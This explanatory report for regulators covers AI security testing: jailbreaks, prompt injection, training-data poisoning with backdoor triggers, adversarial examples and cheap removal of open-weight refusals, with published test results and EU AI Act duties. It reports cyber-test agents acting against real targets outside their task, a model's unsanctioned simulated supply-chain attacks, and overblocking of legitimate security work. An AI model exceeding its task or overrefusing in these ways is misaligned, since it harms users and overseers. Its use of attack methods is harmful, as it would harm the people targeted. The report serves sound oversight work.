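# What AI Security Testing Means for Regulators: Requirements, Evidence and Disclosure

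## What security testing of AI systems is and what regulators use it for

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it under agreed conditions to learn how much effort it takes to make the system misbehave. The practice comes from computer security, where companies have long paid people to break into their networks. Testers measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. This differs from everyday reliability. A translation program that garbles one sentence in a thousand may serve tourists well because they aren't looking for that sentence, but an attacker can search for it and use it repeatedly.

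The attacks exploit the way these systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues catalogued them in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as voluntary guidance. It covers predictive systems, which sort or score things (spam filters, face recognition, fraud detection), and generative systems, which produce text, images or code. A regulator of banks or border gates may well deal more often with predictive systems than with chatbots, which get most of the public attention.

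### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often in ways people can't see, so that a model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, a vision system mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. Criminals use cruder versions, and Vassilev and colleagues give two cases. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. In the second case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring.

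A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to get into someone else's phone, then answer when the question is worded differently. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests to one model, so once one person finds it, others can copy it for their own requests.

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which make it act against its user. An everyday example comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter has a model score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker; here the user is the victim, so closing users' accounts does nothing to help. The danger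 grows with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, because a hidden instruction can then set off an action, for instance forwarding private messages. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more widely, to include a user overriding the instructions of the company that built the application. Anyone reading test results should check which sense the tester had in mind.)

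Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Researchers showed in 2008 that spam padded with words from legitimate mail could teach a spam filter to block genuine messages. Developers of large generative models gather training data from many websites, and usually no single organisation controls all of it.

### The vocabulary of a test

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, or account bans. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards stop people who have access to a model from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep people who would misuse it from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.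 Safeguards can also refuse legitimate requests, which is called overblocking. If a test ignores overblocking, a model that refuses everything will get the highest score. Anyone can download, alter and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users who run one themselves can remove its refusals and switch off the filters.

Red-teaming means testing a system by having skilled people or programs attack it. A red team needs a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. The attacker might want to take a service down, make it give wrong results, extract private information or get help with something forbidden. Their access can range from typing questions like any customer to changing the model's parameters. Their knowledge of the system can range from almost nothing (a black-box attack) to everything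 (a white-box attack). A test that assumes a curious customer with an hour yields little information about what a funded group could do in a month. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, is usually a harder test.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve a defined harmful result. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker got and what counted as harmful.

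### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to make the model do what it should refuse. Developers often report both under the heading of safety, and the two are easy to confuse.

AISI runs both capability tests and safeguard tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that, for its capability tests in chemistry and biology, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject and compared models' scores with those of PhD holders, who got roughly 40 to 50 per cent. To test cyber capabilities, it has agents work on simulated targets. In one series of these tests, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real targets outside the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment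 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of the work. In safeguard tests, AISI's staff pose as attackers, try to extract answers that the developer's policies forbid, and record how long an expert needs to succeed.

Confusing capability tests with safeguard tests can lead people to underestimate or overestimate the danger a model poses. If the safeguards stay on during a capability test, testers can mistake a refusal for inability. A jailbreak that gets a model to discuss a forbidden subject is of limited concern if the model has no dangerous information to give, or if the jailbreak garbles its answers. That is presumably why *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research centre GovAI, recommends that developers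 report both how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.

The two tests also support different claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between arguing that a system cannot do something and arguing that it cannot do it with existing safeguards in place. Capability tests alone can support an inability argument, which no longer holds when the next model turns out to be more capable. An argument from safeguards also needs safeguard tests, and a new jailbreak can suddenly invalidate it for the same model.

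A regulator cannot infer how well a model resists attacks from how capable it is, or the reverse. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for under a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). According to AISI, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

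Some tests fit neither description. In September 2026 AISI examined what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attempt without being asked during simulated cybersecurity exercises. It switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking activity, to see how the model behaved without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned attack activity than from two earlier OpenAI models. The results do not show how well OpenAI's safeguards work, because the relevant safeguards were off.

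### Why a failed attack proves so little

One successful attack proves that an AI system has a weakness, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that it has none, because a better-funded or luckier attacker may later succeed. Most difficulties in regulating AI security come from this asymmetry.

In July 2026, for example, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. That Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so reflects the limits of FAR.AI's methods, skill and budget as well as the security of the models.

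Running more attempts helps less than one might expect, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. If 300 attempts were independent random draws from everything that real attackers will try, and all of them failed, the true success rate would very probably be below 1 per cent. But real attackers keep what works, improve it and pass it on, and no tester can sample methods that nobody has invented yet. Research bears this out. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another used adaptive attacks to get past thirteen existing defences.

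Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. Proofs for AI exist only in narrow cases, such as small networks or limited changes to an image, and Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. They also cite a theorem showing that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The theorem does not establish how long an attacker would need to find that prompt, so testing is still useful. Testers can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than most would-be attackers will spend. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so regulators can more or less assume that a system has one, and the useful measure is usually how much effort it takes to break the system.

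Capability tests have a similar problem. A model that fails a task might succeed with better tools. AISI found that, in late 2024, well-designed supporting software raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent over the best models with a minimal set-up. In both kinds of test, a weak or hurried tester makes the product look safer than it is. Regulators should bear this in mind when the developer chooses the tester.

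A successful attack is also limited as evidence, because it shows that the safeguard failed but not that harm would follow. A model can comply with a forbidden request and still give answers that are wrong or that a novice could not use.

### How these flaws differ from software bugs

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so there is no faulty line of code to correct and patch, as there is with an ordinary bug. Filters that block known phrases don't solve the problem, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. He therefore considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, as security specialists often do. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box on a web page and the site's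 database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by writing database queries so that the database never treats what arrives in the box as a command, and the attack, which peaked around 2010, is now rare. Vassilev and colleagues do liken the two flaws, and there is no real disagreement about the cause, but the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023), an early workshop report, describes broader differences between flaws in AI systems and those in conventional software. AI flaws are statistical and arise from the interaction of training data with the training algorithm, so they are hard to predict before training, and nobody can test every possible input afterwards. A fix may require expensive retraining and can make the model worse at legitimate tasks. The developer of an open-weight model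 cannot patch copies that other people are already running. People may also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, someone whose sunglasses defeat a face recognition camera may be attacking it or may only be wearing them for the sun.

An attack on one model sometimes works on another and sometimes doesn't, so a regulator can't safely assume either. Musser and colleagues warned that attacks and fixes may not carry over between versions of the same model. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that are built on a substitute model and succeed against a different company's product, which makes freely available open-weight models useful for attackers to practice on. It therefore makes sense to ask other developers to check their products when an attack on one is reported. The next version of a product also still needs testing after its developer reports a fix.

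Fixes may also not last. Training a model to refuse one wording of a request usually makes the unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it, and later changes to the model can weaken the defence. For example, compressing a model to run on a phone can introduce weaknesses that the full-size model lacked. AISI therefore recommends that developers reassess safeguards regularly, even those that were good enough at launch.

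Musser and colleagues expected developers to leave systems with known flaws in service more often and manage the risk. One of their co-authors, Dempsey (2023), suggested in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* that such flaws may resemble algorithmic bias more than software bugs, but still urged regulators to deal with them under cybersecurity law. That seems reasonable, because testers need to measure these flaws as they would bias, as a rate across many cases, while regulators can adapt the reporting and repair practices already established under cybersecurity law.

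### The decisions that rest on test results

Governments test AI systems partly to stay informed. In October 2024, AISI's reasons for repeated evaluation included staying aware of emerging risks and tracking capabilities and safeguards over time. Regulators use the results for more specific purposes.

One way regulators use security testing is to decide what to require. A rule that no attack may succeed would be impossible to meet, so a workable rule has to state which attackers a safeguard must withstand and how much effort a successful attack must take. Technical bodies can advise on this but may not want to decide it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements but hopes that good practice will later inform formal standards.

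Regulators must also judge whether a developer's evidence is sufficient. GovAI's report finds no agreed way to tell whether safeguards are effective, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, describe existing tests as a patchwork that is hard to connect to real decisions. They propose a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A red team first estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then combines that estimate with capability test results and an analysis of likely attackers to model how far the safeguards would deter real misuse. The model produces an estimate of risk that can be compared with a threshold. That estimate is only as good as its assumptions about attackers, but a regulator can at least see and challenge those assumptions.

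People also report attacks after a model is released. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could monitor risk continuously, through ongoing tests or rewards for reported jailbreaks, and strengthen the safeguards or change how it offers the model if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable. A regulator has to decide when to leave this to the developer and when to step in. Many reports come from outside researchers. Under coordinated disclosure, they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. A safe harbour, which is a legal or contractual promise not to punish research done in good faith, lets them do this without fear of a lawsuit.

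The remaining decision is what to make public. AISI publishes trends but withholds the details of its high-risk test tasks. It suggests that developers show their full justification to selected outsiders and publish a redacted version. Published results let buyers and legislators compare products, but publishing an attack that still works helps attackers, possibly against other companies' models too. Developers can wait for a fix before publishing an attack, but for an open-weight model there may never be one.

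## What the tests have found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the widest published set of safeguard tests and draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems. It does not name the models, so it gives a general picture but cannot be used to compare products. Results for named models come mostly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards, and from a few outside testers.

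### Jailbreaks in every system AISI tested

AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Regulators should therefore judge the worst a skilled attacker could get out of a model by how it performs with its safeguards off.

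AISI tried to get answers about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI links the improvement to extra layers of defence at several companies, such as better refusal training, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and quicker fixes for known jailbreaks.

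AISI compared only two systems and does not say whether one developer made both, so the 40-fold difference does not establish a rate of progress. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, nevertheless describes it as an improvement between model generations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". The ten-minute figure also excludes the work of whoever first discovered the public jailbreak. Still, the result supports the view that regulators can reasonably expect developers to block publicly known jailbreaks before release, which a leading system failed to do in 2024 or 2025.

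Seven hours is about a day's work for one expert. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, and its own testers sometimes have help that outsiders lack. For example, when they tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and access to the safety monitor's reasoning. Safeguards of this quality could satisfy a rule aimed at casual misuse, but not one aimed at a group that can employ an expert for a week.

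### Differences between companies, subjects and forms of access

Davies points out that jailbreaking looks easy on social media but can look hard in company papers. Both impressions can be right, because the difficulty varies by subject and by model. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get answers on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

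The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The choice of test is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even though CAISI was comparing Chinese models with those of its own country.

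AISI attributes part of the variation to companies' choices about which models and subjects to protect. Some monitoring programs check for only one kind of misuse. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to block without refusing legitimate requests, whereas criminals and defenders ask many of the same questions about software flaws. AISI found gaps even within a single subject, where models answered some malicious requests outright. A good result on biological misuse is therefore weak evidence about fraud or hacking, and regulators have to specify which subjects a requirement covers.

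Regulators can't assume that newer models will resist attacks better because they are more capable. AISI found a weak positive correlation between capability and robustness, but Davies considers the gain small next to the 40-fold difference between the two systems. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the program monitoring it is too weak to follow the conversation. AISI's comparison is rough, but it is enough to reject the argument that a more capable model needs less safeguard testing.

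Some companies let customers train a model further or use it without some of its filters, and AISI warns that this can introduce weaknesses that are hard to repair. A regulator should ask for test results for each form of access a company offers.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so someone will probably eventually offer that ability without good defences. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay misuse and give governments and defenders time to prepare. Regulators therefore have a reason to apply the strictest requirements to the most capable and widely used models first, and to decide early how to use that time.

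### Results for named models in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, describes a test by AISI, a government body, of the model's defences against misuse for hacking. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. It reports that the final set-up blocked every serious hacking jailbreak confirmed by its other outside testers, but AISI could not verify that set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. A regulator could close this gap with a fairly modest rule giving the tester a working copy of the final safeguards and time to attack them before release.

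Three months later, FAR.AI failed to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, in the comparison where two rival models were each jailbroken for under $300. The model's own refusals were probably not the main reason the jailbreaks failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how several OpenAI models responded to a fixed set of jailbreaks with the surrounding filters switched off. The table gives the percentage of attempts each model refused, with margins of error of about one to five percentage points.

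| Subject of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Hacking | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology requests, so the filters around it presumably provided most of the protection in FAR.AI's tests. A regulator reading a robustness figure needs to know which safeguards the tester left on, and shouldn't apply a result for the full product to a version that a customer runs without the filters.

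The table exaggerates the improvement from one generation to the next. OpenAI used attacking programs to write the prompts and told them to beat its earlier models, which partly explains those models' low scores. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's scores more convincing, though OpenAI ran that program too. The scores also vary within the GPT-6 family. Luna, the cheapest of the three models, let through about a quarter of the biology jailbreaks, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's better scores may be due to excessive refusals. Developers should therefore submit separate results for each model, even when the models share a name and a release date.

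OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs. If these chips rent for $1 to $2 an hour, that part would cost $200,000 to $400,000. The search had advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to the model's reasoning. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack software, and OpenAI then worked to block them.

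Four private red teams, which knew more about the safeguards than ordinary customers, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model capable enough to do the task well. That definition is sensible for many purposes, but the red teams may have found lesser jailbreaks that it excludes. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind. The result can support a claim that serious jailbreaks are hard to find, but a regulator would need to know the red teams' hours and budgets to judge how hard.

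In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for a single task. It reasons that serious help with hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak for each one will find the work increasingly hard and get worse results. This seems plausible for a long attack on a computer network, but less convincing where one answer could do the damage. A regulator might therefore accept the argument for hacking and still ask for tests of single answers in other subjects.

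In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods spread, hours of expert work will become a poor measure of security, and regulators would be wise to state requirements in money and computing power as well.

Stronger safeguards have also hindered legitimate users. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra on biology requests that it had sorted into harmful and harmless. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the harmful ones, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent. SecureBio counted answers with no real substance as refusals. The effect on legitimate users is much larger in computer security, where defenders often write a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks with ordinary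 access and 92 per cent through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. A regulator can therefore ask for overblocking rates alongside refusal rates. It can also hold developers to a strict rule for the general public while letting them give vetted professionals wider access.

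### Hijacked agents

The largest public test of prompt injection was the Agent Security Challenge, a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 realistic settings. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by handing over private data or making an illicit payment. AISI counts about 62,000 vulnerabilities, which would mean that roughly one attack in 30 succeeded.

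That average makes the agents look safer than they were, because attackers can keep trying. When Zou and colleagues reused the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The competition attracted people who enjoy attacking AI systems, and their success rate doesn't show how often criminals succeed against real products. But because repeated attempts worked so often, a low success rate per attempt can't serve as a pass mark for any agent that reads messages from strangers.

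In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and web browser on a customer's behalf. CAISI's experts combined flaws in conventional software with a hijacking of the model. According to OpenAI, this could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

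This was one attack on one product, and the 50 per cent figure applies to the demonstration, not to a typical customer's risk. But a team that examined only the model, or only the software around it, might have missed the combination. Regulators can reasonably require testers of agents to have skills in both areas. The quick repair also suggests that short deadlines are realistic when conventional software is part of the problem, though one case is weak evidence for a general deadline.

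Newer models resist hijacking better. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering programming, tool use and control of a computer. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own automated tests produced more favourable results, with Astra resisting 99.79 per cent of hidden instructions, up from 96.23 per cent.

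The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the attacks differed and OpenAI counted single attempts. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, and Gray Swan's figure of 8.5 per cent is nearly three times that. Regulators have good reason to ask for results on attacks that the developer didn't write, with the number of attempts stated. They also have reason to limit what an agent may do without its user's approval, because even a low success rate is enough for an attacker who can send the same hidden instruction to thousands of inboxes.

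### Poisoned training data

In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning that AISI calls the largest of its kind to date. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. This undermined the earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The researchers trained language models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the backdoor made the model produce harmless gibberish.

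About 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, that is a tiny fraction of one per cent of the training text. A hundred documents did not work reliably. Almost anyone could write 250 documents, but the experiment did not test how hard it is to get them into a developer's training data.

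The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The experiment does not show whether a similar number of documents could make a leading model leak data or ignore its safeguards, or whether a backdoor would survive the later training that commercial models go through. UK AISI says that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed".

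Poisoning can work even when a training set is very large and 99.9 per cent of it is clean, so a developer's assurances on either point are weak evidence that a model is safe. A regulator can learn more by asking where the data came from and who could have altered it than by testing the finished model, because a tester who doesn't know the phrase that triggers the poisoned behaviour is unlikely to find it.

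### Open-weight models

AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes an early experiment that did this to the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, using a single AI chip. Afterwards the model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in two tests, and it kept its general abilities. Llama 2 is an old model, but AISI's more recent findings are similar, and AISI has seen only limited progress on defences, even in academic work.

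Testing refusals in an open-weight model as released measures only how it behaves for users who don't modify it. That may be enough for a rule about what a consumer app shows to children. For rules about serious misuse, the regulator needs a capability test done before release with the refusals removed, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

How much safeguards on closed models matter depends on what open-weight models can do. In 2026 UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is a rough guide to how long good safeguards on closed models can delay access to new hacking abilities. A regulator who needs a year to prepare for such an ability will probably not get it from safeguards alone.

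Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Users can't switch this filtering off, because it happens before training. When UK AISI wrote its trends report in 2025, early evidence suggested that filtering could remove harmful abilities and keep useful ones, but it was unclear how precisely. In October 2026, AISI published a study of filtering in open-weight protein models, which are specialised systems for biological research. The filtering was effective and selective, but it did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on new data.

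That makes filtering one of the few safeguards that could justify an open-weight release. A regulator could give a developer credit for it if testers have also tried to restore the missing ability through fine-tuning and reported what data and computing they used. The study covered protein models, so developers of general chatbots would need their own evidence.

### Image classifiers in vehicles and medical devices

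Attacks on image classifiers have a longer research history, which includes a physical test of the altered stop sign. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from various distances and angles. Their classifier misclassified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

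The researchers had trained this classifier themselves and knew everything about it. A car on sale may also use maps, several cameras and other checks, so the 84.8 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often a real vehicle would drive through a junction. Tencent's Keen Security Lab provided more direct evidence in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), when it used a few small stickers on the road to steer a Tesla towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern because a driver can take over at any time, but that argument is weaker for vehicles without a driver. These experiments justify requiring manufacturers to test the whole vehicle, not just the classifier, against deliberate changes to signs and road markings.

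In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked three medical image classifiers. The classifiers looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in pictures of skin. With full knowledge of the models, the researchers cut the accuracy of all three to about zero by making changes to the images that a doctor would be unlikely to notice. They suggested insurance fraud as a likely motive, since a clinic could alter an image to get approval for a profitable treatment.

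The models tested were research models, not approved devices, and the attacker had to alter the image file before the classifier received it. Still, a device's accuracy on ordinary patients is no evidence that it can withstand fraud, so a regulator who approves a device on accuracy alone doesn't know whether it can. A manufacturer could send images straight from the scanner to the classifier, with a digital signature that reveals any change. This may be cheaper than building a more robust classifier, and a regulator could ask for it today.

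## What current laws and bills require

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States specifies how well an AI system must resist attacks. The duties in force in December 2026 fall mainly on developers of the largest models. These companies must report serious incidents and either test their models or publish how they assess them, but they largely decide for themselves what result is good enough. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act contains a broader duty to build attack-resistant systems, but that duty won't apply before December 2027.

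### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act became law in 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risks they pose. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in university admissions, credit scoring or policing, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. The provider must comply, which is roughly the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

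These duties were due to start in August 2026 for standalone systems and August 2027 for AI built into products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Until the new dates, no authority can penalise a provider for breaching Article 15, though medical device law and other product rules still apply.

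The high-risk category leaves out some systems that criminals already attack. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes software that only confirms people are who they claim to be and software that detects financial fraud. A face recognition service like the one the New Jersey man fooled with wigs would therefore probably fall outside Article 15. So would a self-driving car, because the Act leaves vehicles to separate approval rules. Regulators of banks and vehicles will need other laws if they want these systems tested against attack.

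For most uses on the list, providers check their own compliance. AI in products such as medical devices often goes through the outside assessment that product law already requires.

### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and their performance must stay consistent for as long as they are in use. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

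Article 15 then requires technical measures to address, "where appropriate", data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". Measures should cover prevention, detection and response, so a provider can't rely only on making the model harder to fool.

The Act's vocabulary can mislead people who know the technical research. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) shows that "robustness" in Article 15 concerns unintentional causes of error, such as noisy data or a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to attack, comes under "cybersecurity". The guidelines that inspired the Act had treated it as part of robustness, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its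 first draft of the law. An official who asks a provider for its "robustness" results may therefore receive only tests that involve no attacker.

Article 15 doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. Prompt injection fits the wording fairly well, since an outsider supplies an input designed to make the model make a mistake. Whether jailbreaks fit is less clear. Nolte and colleagues consider them closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but the attacker is often a customer who is allowed to use the system, and a provider could argue that this customer is not an unauthorised third party. The better reading is probably that permission to use a system doesn't include permission to break its safeguards. It would help if the Commission settled this in its guidelines before the duty applies.

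### What Article 15 leaves open

The largest gap is that the Act does not define what level of security is appropriate. Nolte and colleagues look for the answer in Articles 8 and 9. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain as long as it is acceptable. But the state of the art is a weak standard where even good defences fail within hours, because a provider could match its best competitors and still sell a system that a determined fraudster can beat.

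Nolte and colleagues also notice that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, and suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own mistakes than over strangers' behaviour. That may read too much into two words, since both duties come under the same general requirement of an appropriate level. Courts have not ruled on the question because the duties don't yet apply.

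Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. A system also includes databases, sensors, filters and the screens people use. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. This approach could miss attacks that depend on several components at once, such as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking the model. Component tests help find the cause of a weakness, but testers still have to attack the whole system.

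Providers can also make a system look more secure by choosing a favourable accuracy measure. Researchers often measure robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy under attack, and the Act lets the provider choose the accuracy measure. Suppose a medical classifier screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill, and gets every case right. An attack that hides all 50 illnesses lowers its overall accuracy only from 100 to 95 per cent, but the share of ill patients it detects falls from 100 per cent to zero. Nolte and colleagues warn of such "robustness hacking" and want standards to specify how providers should choose a measure.

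The Act leaves several other terms undefined. It doesn't specify how much performance may vary and still be consistent, which matters for security because a new attack can suddenly make a system that performed well fail. "Model flaws" could mean coding errors or any weakness that an attacker can exploit, and Nolte and colleagues prefer the second meaning. To identify weaknesses specific to AI, they propose asking whether the weakness would disappear if a program with hand-written rules replaced the model. By that test, an adversarial example exploits an AI weakness, but a stolen administrator password doesn't.

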